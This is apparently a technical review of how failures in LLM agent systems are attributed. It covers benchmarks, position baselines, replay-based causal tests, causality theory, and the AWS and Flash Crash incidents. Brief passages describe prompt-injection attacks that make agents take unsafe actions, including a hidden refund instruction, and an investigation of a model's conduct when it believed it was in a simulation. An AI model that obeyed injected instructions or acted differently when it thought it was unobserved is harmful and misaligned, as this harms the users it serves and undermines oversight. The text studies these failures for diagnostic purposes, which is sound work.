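The last-step rule does so well in the top three rows because most of these agents fail by giving up. In one typical run, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. Nothing it did ruled out the change, so no step made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif still had to label a step, and by convention they chose the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

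They also checked how often a failure has a decisive step that replay can verify, a point after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the right database. Replay could verify such a step in 66 of the Llama 8B agent's 596 failures (11.1%). In those 66, the labelled step tended to be in the middle of the run, and the position rules did little better than chance.

The 11.1% figure varies by task. It was 2.3% for the shop and 36.4% for the airline, and in a newer version of the benchmark, 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures at telephone support had a verifiable step. The figure also depends on the definition of a decisive step. An agent that gives up never makes success impossible, but it might well have succeeded if made to carry on, so many of the other 530 failures could still have a decisive step under Who&When's definition. The finding does show that a benchmark for locating the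 step that made failure unavoidable needs to report how often such a step exists.

This confusion also causes some of the judges' errors. A judge built on Mistral's 24B model matched 41% of the labels for the Llama 8B airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, it matched 85%. It could already read the runs, but had been looking for an earlier cause.

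The last-step rule therefore gets its very high scores on labels that Naagarajan and Streif set themselves, as they point out. Position explains much less on Who&When, though some results there are still worse than a simple position rule. The original paper's best step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs was 8.8%, below the 12% from always naming the last step. But the best published methods score far above the rules, with about 52% against 16% on the algorithm-generated runs. CHIEF also scores well above them.

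On *Who&When Pro* the problem is larger. Xu and Gao tested a rule that names the same step in every run of a given system, either the final step or the one before it. The rule was right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs, and in 78.8% of those from MathChat, a system for mathematics problems. On the video runs, guessing the final step scored 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. ALFAgent is an exception. The rule found only 2 of its 311 errors, so position does not explain the judges' scores there.

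As a simple remedy, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best position rule from the accuracy of the method. They choose the rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other. A method that does not use the content then scores about zero.

### Clues left by the injection

ALFAgent's runs have a different weakness. After the injected error, the system continues without recording any reasoning, so one can correctly identify the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs by choosing the last step that contains reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

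The wording of individual steps also reveals the error. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately, and it found the error in all 311 runs, relying on words such as "already", "keeps" and "now". In one run, the agent states at step 8 that it has already checked the drawers and accounted for the book, although step 7 records that the book was not there. One would expect a judge to need both steps to see that mistake. On smolagents, the only other text system in the benchmark that records reasoning, the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs.

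Xu and Gao tested whether judges use the point where the reasoning stops as a clue to the error's location. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0, but neither model moved any of its previously correct answers to the new last step with reasoning. General-purpose judges evidently do not depend on where the reasoning stops.

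Models trained on the benchmark's labels rely on the later reasoning fields being empty. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on ALFAgent runs, twice each with different seeds. All four versions scored between 99.7% and 100% on new runs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, so a developer choosing a judge by its score would have picked one of them. When the later reasoning fields were no longer empty, the two versions of the smaller model lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and those of the larger model lost 35.7 and 30.9.

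The classifier may be detecting the mistake itself rather than a trace of the injection, because the sentence at the faulty step may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it. Xu and Gao say that their tests cannot distinguish these two explanations. They tested the effect of moving a clue on ALFAgent only.

Still, results on a second benchmark, AFTraj, support the same conclusion. It mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own, and a word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 both score 50.3% on it. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Most of the natural failures came from one kind of task, which may explain part of the gap. But the failures in a developer's own system will be natural ones, so the classifier's overall score would badly overstate how well it works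 for her.

Even the choice of metric can make two methods appear tied. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counts, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

These results cast some doubt on other trained methods. Zhang and colleagues trained AgenTracer partly on inserted faults, and Xu and Gao did not test it. AgenTracer did help working teams, which is some evidence that it learned more than clues. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models, and these located the failing step far more often than the models did when prompted. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifiers found the step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When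 runs, and prompting the model found it in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the models' activations hold information about the failure that is missing from their answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled steps, so they may partly have learned the annotators' habits.

*BLADE* (2026) removes the metadata that reveals where an error was injected before it scores methods on *Who&When Pro*. This is a sensible precaution, but the wording of the faulty step may still reveal the error. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses the injected failures only to analyse the parts of its method, and tests how well the method locates errors on natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* offers 1,140 failures for such tests, all observed rather than injected.

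### More than one right answer

With natural failures, someone has to decide which component to label as responsible, a problem that injection was meant to solve. In the kettle case, one expert could reasonably blame the reader, another the lookup component, and a third the writer for not asking about the delivery date before refusing.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is normal for analysts to blame different steps, because they have different ideas of how a task should have gone. For example, one expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it fine to start by writing code. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 runs from 121 systems. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done. The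 experts differed in up to about 60% of cases.

MP-Bench keeps the disagreement among experts and ranks steps by how many experts marked them. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of what the experts had found, with similar reasons. They conclude that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came mostly from requiring a single answer rather than from the models' inability.

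That conclusion seems too strong. Scoring several guesses against several acceptable answers produces more matches even if the guesses are poor, so the comparison needs a baseline of guesses made without using the content. Some disagreement between experts is also error. And newer models got about half of the steps right on Who&When's shorter runs even though only one answer was accepted, so the models' ability did matter.

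The underlying point still holds, though. The four recent judges that Shen and colleagues used often disagreed, as TraceElephant's annotators did. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. Injecting an error partly solves this problem, because the injected error is a known cause regardless of expert opinion. But it may not be the only cause, as the verifier in the briefing example shows. *Who&When Pro* partly allows for this by accepting several answers for some runs, as *DeFA* (2026) notes.

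### What a score is still good for

A high score shows that the judge uses the content of the trace and often agrees with people about where to look if the score is well above that of the best position rule, was measured on natural failures, and comes from a judge that did not learn from the same benchmark's labels. The best results on Who&When meet the first two conditions, and those of the general-purpose models probably meet the third.

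This is useful to a developer with a 29-step trace if she treats the answer as a starting point. In and colleagues recommend sampling a judge several times and combining different models, which gives her a short list of steps. She can begin with the ones that most judges name. Judges may look for different things, so she should also tell them whether she wants the origin of the error or the last missed chance to stop it.

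A judge's score is little evidence of whether it can recognise a harmless mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that attribution on *Who&When Pro* begins with a run that has already failed, so the judge knows that something went wrong. When Shen and colleagues also gave judges successful runs, one of the two newest judges flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 and the other in all 10. As with MAST's labels, then, a mistake that a judge finds in a failed run need not be the cause of the failure. To find out whether it is, someone has to correct the step and run the case again, and benchmarks such as *ReplayRCA* (2026) include that test in their scoring.

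## Testing a suspected cause by changing it

Reading traces cannot show that an event caused a failure, because something else may have caused both. For example, difficult tasks may lead to both careless checking and failure, and careless checking would then be common in failed runs even if it did no harm.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced a simpler form of this problem in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that test whether attackers can lead agents into unsafe actions. They asked which channel carried the successful attacks. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent in a response from a service it used. This high share mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 225 of the 266 classified tasks (84.6%) delivered the content that way to begin with. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), where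 1 means no difference.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one step, input or component, made to see how the outcome changes. It can distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the outcome, because the investigator, rather than the difficulty of the task, determines what happens at that step. If she replaces careless checking with careful checking and repeated runs fail as often as before, the careless checking probably didn't cause the original failure.

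### The but-for test

Courts ask whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's act. An investigator can ask the same about an agent by restoring the run to the suspected step, replacing the faulty action with a correct one and letting the run continue. In the kettle case, she would put the delivery date back into the reader's output and see whether the shop still refuses the refund.

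The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same result. In a well-known example that Halpern (2015) uses in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

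*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, repairs the test by applying it under changed circumstances. It describes a situation as a set of variables, each with an equation for how it depends on the others. If we suppose that Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw now passes the test. But supposing that Suzy does not throw could make Billy's throw a cause in the same way. Halpern and Pearl therefore restricted which circumstances count, and they revised the restrictions because of later counterexamples.

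Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets the investigator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If the investigator removes Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks whichever other facts are held fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

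Agents can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file at 9:00, and a scheduled clean-up that would have deleted it at 9:05 finds nothing to delete. If an engineer removes the agent's command and reruns everything live, the clean-up deletes the file anyway. To apply Halpern's version, she removes the command but keeps the clean-up's recorded result, in which it deleted nothing, and reruns the rest. The file survives, which identifies the agent's command as the cause. A replay tool that can mix recorded results with live ones therefore lets engineers run this test, as well as saving money.

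### Two faults with equal shares

Many failed runs contain more than one fault. We can consider two versions of the failure by the team of agents that prepares a briefing about a town.

In the version with two wrong facts, the researcher invents the year a bridge opened and the writer gets the mayor's name wrong. The client rejects any briefing that contains an error, so both components need correcting. In the original version, with a missed check, the verifier lets the invented year through, so correcting either the researcher or the verifier is enough.

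| Corrected | Two wrong facts | Missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | Failure | Failure |
| Researcher only | Failure | Success |
| Writer or verifier only | Failure | Success |
| Both components | Success | Success |

Each fault passes the but-for test in the case with the missed check, but neither does in the case with two wrong facts, because correcting one leaves the other in place. In the second case, under Halpern's newer definition, the two faults together are the cause and each is part of it. Under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, each fault is a cause in both cases, so those definitions don't distinguish between them.

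People often score components with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A component's score is the amount its correction adds, averaged over every order in which the components could be corrected. With two wrong facts, the first correction adds nothing and the second adds the whole gain. With the missed check, the first correction adds the whole gain and the second adds nothing. The researcher and the writer each go first in one of the two orders, so in both cases each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.

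So the shares are identical, although a single repair would solve the whole problem in one version and none of it in the other. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why. With two parts, each Shapley value is the sum of the part's own contribution, half of the redundancy (what either part could achieve alone) and half of the synergy (what the parts achieve only together). The missed check is pure redundancy and the two wrong facts are pure synergy, so each part receives half of the total in both versions.

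A second number, the Shapley interaction index, can distinguish the two cases. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) describes this index, which measures how the presence of one component changes the contribution of another. For two components, it is the gain from correcting both minus the gains from correcting each alone. That gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the two wrong facts and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the missed check. For ten components, the shares and pairwise indices total 55 numbers, while a complete description needs about a thousand.

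Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers an alternative whose numbers need not add up to 1. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this cause would change the outcome. Each voter in an 11–0 victory gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch first, and each winning voter in a 6–5 victory gets 1. Each of the two wrong facts gets 1/2, because somebody has to correct the other one first, while the researcher and the verifier in the missed check each get 1. These numbers are more informative for planning repairs than the equal shares.

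All of these verdicts depend on how the situation is described. Suppose the model of the briefing has separate variables for "rejected for the date only", "rejected for the name only" and "rejected for both". An investigator can then hold the first two at their actual value, false, and correct the date. The briefing can no longer be rejected for both reasons, and a rejection for the name alone is ruled out because that variable is held at false. The briefing is therefore not rejected, and the wrong date counts as a full cause. Halpern considers this desirable, because anyone who includes such variables presumably cares how the failure came about. He also admits that he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. An investigator should state which variables she used before she names the cause.

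His equations also assume that the circumstances determine the outcome, which isn't true when an agent makes random choices. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions a recent extension to nondeterministic models. Tools for agents mostly use the more direct method of comparing how often the failure occurs with and without the change.

### Redrawing one decision

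Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, treats a run as a causal model of this kind. At each step the language model draws an action, a tool returns a result, and both become part of the model's next input. A user-supplied function scores the final outcome between 0 and 1.

The program's basic operation keeps all recorded actions before a step, lets the same model decide again at that step, and runs the agent forward from there many times. If the failure then becomes much rarer, the outcome depended on how that decision happened to turn out. The program can also intervene more strongly by forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or swapping the model from some step onwards.

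Suppose a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to grant a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to pay and issues the refund. The agent has a 40% chance of deciding wrongly each time it makes the decision, and it always carries out what it decides. Rerunning the agent from the refund step leaves the failure rate at 100%, because the decision has already been made. Rerunning it from the decision lowers the rate to 40%, but so does rerunning it from the harmless lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again.

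Shah therefore selects the latest step whose redrawing still has an effect clearly different from zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. This step, here the decision, is called the point of commitment. It is closer to the step where failure became unavoidable than to the step where the error began. In the missed-check briefing, the rule would select the verifier if the verifier sometimes opens the archive when it decides again.

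Redrawing also misses systematic faults. If the kettle shop's reader drops the delivery date every time, redrawing its output never changes the outcome, so the fault looks harmless. An investigator who suspects such a fault has to force the correct output instead.

When faults interact, the program estimates each step's Shapley share by holding different sets of steps at their recorded actions and redrawing the others. Shah tested this on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The exact total effect is 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of fresh draws. Failure is certain when both steps are held at their recorded errors, and happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) when both are redrawn. Each step should therefore get half the total effect, 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that played no part.

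The program also found the one pivotal step in another artificial model. These are the only two validations, and they show that the calculations recover a planted structure, but not how often the program finds the cause of a real agent's failure. Shah argues that any attribution method needs such tests with known answers, which is reasonable, but a three-step model leaves out most of what makes real runs hard. The program does not cover tools with real side effects.

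### Comparing a repair with a placebo

A rerun can succeed by luck, regardless of what the investigator changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. Suppose the agent would recover by itself in 20% of continuations. With five replacements that have no effect, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so the method will often flag a step that did not cause the failure.

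*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, deals with this by adding a placebo. A model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

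ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Here t is the step, a_t is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and k = 5 is the number of continuations. Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Two of the models proposed a new email at step 43. The agent succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations with that email and in 1 of 5 with its own, so the score is 100 × (4/5 − 1/5) = +60 points. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with the changed refund but did in 3 of 5 continuations with the original, so the score is −60 points.

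Five continuations is a small sample. Even if a change had no effect, the two success rates would differ by at least 60 points about one time in five when half of the ten continuations succeed. The averages over many failures are therefore more reliable than the score for any single failure.

*ReplayRCA* uses 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated back office of an online shop, where small models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. For each run, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. When the software replayed the agent's own action at an early point in the run, the agent recovered in at most one of five continuations. The replacement action can't carry advice, because the software removes or shortens free text. A model therefore has to find an action that helps the agent recover, such as opening a document the agent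 had skipped.

Of 13 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when given more. The placebo matters because replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, which the score correctly excludes.

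The test's results also differ from those of a comparison with labels. If the correct label is taken to be the step that most other models chose, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first, but it ties for seventh on causal repair. Always choosing the last step, which works well on some labelled benchmarks, lowered another model's score by 17.1 points.

For five of the failures, no model found a repair in any continuation. *ReplayRCA* points out that some failures, like the briefing with two wrong facts, combine several independent mistakes, so no single correction can fix them. A suitable action may also have existed that none of the 13 models found.

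A developer with one failed run should not rely on one diagnosis. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step as the first time in 74% of them, and its scores for individual failures differed by 21 points on average. The results also come from a single simulated environment, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### When an effective repair is not the original cause

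Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. *ReplayRCA* gives equal credit for making the agent read the policy at step 5 and for making it issue the right amount at step 40. Both repairs work, but the error began at step 5. A repair can also work at a step where nothing went wrong. If a database is down, switching the agent to a backup copy may let the run succeed, though the agent's choice of database did not cause the outage.

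The best repair also depends on which model carries out the rest of the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In one failed run by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the best repair was to go to the fridge at step 0. When a 14-billion-parameter version took over, the best repair was the same action at step 20, because the larger model succeeded without help from step 0. The failed run was the same in both tests, so its original cause was also the same, and only the value of the repairs changed.

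Liao and Liang measured a repair's net gain, the same quantity that *ReplayRCA* estimates, on 60 failures of the smaller model. When they chose repairs by testing them on the larger model, the smaller model's chance of success was 0.25 lower than when they tested them on the smaller model itself. Twenty trials per repair on the larger model were no more useful than two on the smaller one. Substituting a more capable model is therefore a poor way to reduce testing. The loss was much smaller in other environments, such as a simulated web shop, where it was 0.07 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

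A success rate alone does not show that a repaired step was the origin of a failure. The developer also has to show that the step received sound input but produced a bad output, and that correcting this output, rather than adding a rescue action, succeeds more often than the placebo. She then has to rule out any earlier step that meets the same conditions. A step can also be at fault even if repairing it doesn't help, because when two steps each introduce a wrong fact, correcting only one can achieve nothing.

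### Changing what the agent remembers

Sometimes the suspected cause is the agent's whole history rather than one action. An agent may fail because it has seen its own earlier mistakes, or simply because the conversation has grown too long. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose to restore the run at some point, change only the history the agent sees and let it continue. Such a test presupposes a faithful restoration. They name four kinds of change:

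1. A *healed history* repairs the earlier errors. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models continued a long task after a history without any errors. Their accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone does some harm.
2. A *counterfactual injection* inserts an error that never happened. In the same experiment, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of inserted errors rose, although Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed stable.
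3. A *provenance swap* attributes the same words to a different source. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took wrong claims such as "5 × 16 = 96" from a model's own reasoning and presented them as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the best of these labels raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two showed no significant change.
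4. A *length-matched synthetic history* replaces the content but keeps the length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had agents play a repeated game of trust with the last 80 rounds in view, and then replaced 78 of those rounds with invented cooperative ones. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, so the content of the history had suppressed cooperation, not its length.

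Such experiments easily change more than intended. In the provenance swap, the researchers left the original claim in the model's reasoning and added a copy under the new label, so the model also saw the claim twice. They tested one model with copies set apart by brackets or tags but with no source given, and found that setting the claim apart explained part of the gain and the label explained the rest. The gain also measures only whether models openly reject the claim, and they often silently worked out the right answer without doing that.

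A changed history may also not match the agent's environment. If an agent has deleted a file and the investigator removes the deletion from its history, the file is still missing, so the agent continues in a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this test measures the effect of what the agent sees, given the damaged environment. To measure the full effect of the mistake, they say, the investigator must restart the agent from before it happened. Such damage can considerably affect later work. In an experiment they cite, coding agents repaired 58.9% of bugs when each began with a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

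*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) tested whether a model's stated belief that its surroundings were simulated explained its conduct in a real incident. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work and resumed the run in simulation. Some edits led the model to state, when asked separately, that its actions would harm real people. The conduct persisted after these edits, so the stated belief alone does not explain it.

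## Explaining a pattern that no single component produced

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin note in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no news explained either movement. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), regulators had a record of the price, time and volume of trades in over 19 billion shares, and of the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. But even a complete list of trades does not explain why prices collapsed and recovered.

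Changing one step and rerunning the case, which can settle why a single agent failed, would not help much either, because the crash would probably have happened even if any one of those trades had not been made. A better explanation is a model of the whole market that leaves out most of the detail, still produces a crash and a recovery, and shows which interactions between traders are needed to produce them.

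### Building and testing a model

To explain such a pattern, an investigator describes it in terms of the whole system, proposes a feedback that could produce it, rebuilds that feedback in a simulation, and then removes one interaction at a time to see when the pattern disappears.

An outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 is a small example. The programs that manage its physical servers can start new work on a server only while they hold a "lease" on it, which they must keep confirming. A database failure made many leases lapse. When the database returned at 2:25 AM, the programs began to re-establish the leases but got stuck. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains that the attempts took so long that they timed out and new attempts then joined the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

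The system-level pattern is that the database works and the programs are busy, but the number of leases stays too low. One possible feedback loop is that expired requests delay new ones until the new ones expire too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programs process 1,000 requests a minute in order of arrival. A request expires after ten minutes, and a replacement then joins the back of the queue. An expired request takes as much work to process as a valid one.

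A backlog of 5,000 requests clears in five minutes. With a backlog of 50,000, the first 10,000 succeed and the other 40,000 expire. The programs still spend the next 40 minutes working on the expired requests, and by then the retries queued behind them have expired too, so no further request ever succeeds. If one interaction is removed, so that the programs discard expired requests without working on them, another 10,000 requests succeed every ten minutes and the backlog is gone after 50 minutes. In this model, the backlog and the retries therefore don't cause a collapse without the wasted work.

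The real recovery fits this account. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the programs, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM all the leases were back. But AWS has not published how its programs treat expired requests, and emptying the queues would also have relieved other kinds of overload. A simulation shows that a feedback can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in this case. Removing an interaction to test whether it caused the pattern can also mislead, as the but-for test can, when either of two interactions would be enough to produce it.

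### Analysis after the event and detection as it happens

The four stages assume that somebody has already noticed the pattern. *An Integrated Approach for the Validation of Emergence in Component-Based Simulation Models* (Szabo and Teo, 2012) distinguishes this "post-mortem" analysis from "live" analysis, which looks for patterns nobody has described yet and needs different data.

For a post-mortem, the investigator has to express the pattern as a variable and log it at every moment, along with the state of each component. The investigator then searches statistically for the components whose combined states best predict the pattern. Szabo and Teo tried this on ten simulated birds that avoid crowding, align their direction with their neighbours' and move towards the middle of the group. They used the position of the flock's centre of mass as the variable and logged it over 20 moves.

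The search returned three sets of seven birds as the best predictors, with six birds common to all three. All the birds follow the same rules and there were only 20 observations, so the choice of birds probably means little. The removal test was more informative. When Szabo and Teo deleted the alignment rule, the flocking stopped and the search no longer found any relationship between the birds and the centre of mass.

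Live analysis needs a stated objective for each component. Software uses these objectives to calculate the expected state of the whole system, and flags any moment when the actual state differs from it by more than a set threshold. In a simulated flock, for example, each bird's objective was to fly north at an average of 20 km/h. Birds simulated alone all left the drawing area within four moves, while birds in the flock stayed inside it and many turned north-west, so the software would flag the difference.

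This version works only if components can run alone, which rules out components such as a program that only passes messages between others. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, add that calculating every combination of individual behaviours is not feasible. They suggest measuring how strongly the components interact and examining only the states where the interaction is strong. They also note that most methods of either kind have worked only on simple models such as flocks. Szabo and Teo leave open whether a flagged state is harmful, and it may not be.

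### How AWS lost a list of addresses

The database failure behind the lapsed leases began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in Northern Virginia because its internet name no longer led to any address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates such names into addresses. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that assigns servers to each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. AWS describes the following sequence, in which A and B stand for two of the Enactors:

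1. A takes a plan, checks that it is newer than the last one applied, and starts working through the names. It is unusually slow and has to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many newer plans. B takes one of these and quickly applies it to every name.
3. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main name and overwrites B's plan with its own old one. A checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check is now out of date.
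5. B's clean-up deletes A's old plan. Because this plan is now in use, all the addresses for the name disappear.
6. The deletion leaves the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor can apply another plan, so people have to repair it.

A list of steps explains this failure because the interaction was short and involved only two running programs. The list also shows which interactions mattered. If A had repeated its check just before writing, the old plan would not have replaced the new one. If the clean-up had spared plans in use, the name would have pointed to outdated addresses for a while instead of to none. Each program followed its instructions, but the instructions did not allow for such a long delay. AWS does not say why A was so slow.

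Engineers had identified the faulty DNS records as the source by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the failure began, according to AWS's summary, or by 12:26 AM according to a running update from Amazon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

The stock market crash took much longer to explain. The US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published preliminary findings with six working hypotheses after twelve days. Their final report followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

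In the regulators' account, investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 PM, the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to CFTC commissioner Chilton in *Crash Cart* (2010). The program sold faster when trading volume rose, CNNMoney reports in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

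High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then began to resell them, largely to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, when these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices then recovered.

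The high-frequency traders behaved that afternoon much as they had on the three days before. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

In 2015, US authorities alleged that another participant, the London trader Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of letting them go through. Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim using the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and imbalances in such distant orders had almost no relation to later prices. The researchers therefore consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they support the regulators' original account, though they cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders.

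Aldrich and colleagues also found that, around the start of the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive later and later in the market's data feeds. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the trades were labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw were unreliable, and returned when the label made the problem clear. In that case, the five-second halt may not have caused the recovery. However, the delays could also have been just a result of the frantic trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary.

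Simulations have not settled whether high-frequency trading causes flash crashes. In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) ran nine versions of a simulated market, each with different trading rules. They found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading itself. They blame the dominance of strategies that respond to the same signals in similar ways, together with safety mechanisms that slowed or stopped different markets at different times. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) compares a simulated market with and without high-frequency traders, and attributes flash crashes to them. In its model, these traders widen the gap between buying and selling prices by using up the available orders, and they all start selling at once.

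Both models depend on many traders reacting alike, so they have more in common than their conclusions suggest. They differ on whether the traders' speed matters, and if both resemble the real crash, that resemblance cannot show which is right. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) starts from one of several broadly similar models, chosen because its traders make no strategic choices. That is a sensible way to keep a model simple, but it is not evidence that the others are wrong. New models keep appearing, such as the one in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026), which examines the role of borrowed money.

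### Why only one explanation is contested

AWS ran all the programs involved in the address failure, so its engineers could read the code and logs, and they can presumably reproduce the same race in a test. By contrast, about 250 firms traded E-mini contracts between 2 and 3 PM on the day of the flash crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the firms' trading programs, cannot reproduce the human traders' decisions, and cannot rerun that afternoon's trading.

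The mechanisms also differ. Once A had written the old plan and B's clean-up had marked it for deletion, the code determined the rest. In the market, the nervous mood, the large sale, the traders' similar reactions and perhaps the late data each made a crash more likely, so people can agree on the events and still disagree about which to call the cause. That choice also matters in court, at least for Sarao.

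AWS's explanation of the outage may be uncontested partly because AWS holds the records and nobody else can check it. Aldrich and colleagues, by contrast, could buy detailed market data and use it to challenge the regulators' account of the crash. AWS's account is convincing because each step follows from the one before, but it has been tested independently much less than the regulators' account.

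### Measuring coordination in groups of agents

Before looking for feedback in a team of language-model agents, an investigator may want to check whether the team does anything beyond what its members do individually. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests this with a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They do not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

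Identical agents do badly at this game. If the sum is 50 too low and every agent adds 10, the sum becomes 50 too high. If they all then subtract 10, it is 50 too low again. To succeed, some agents have to change their contributions while others keep theirs the same.

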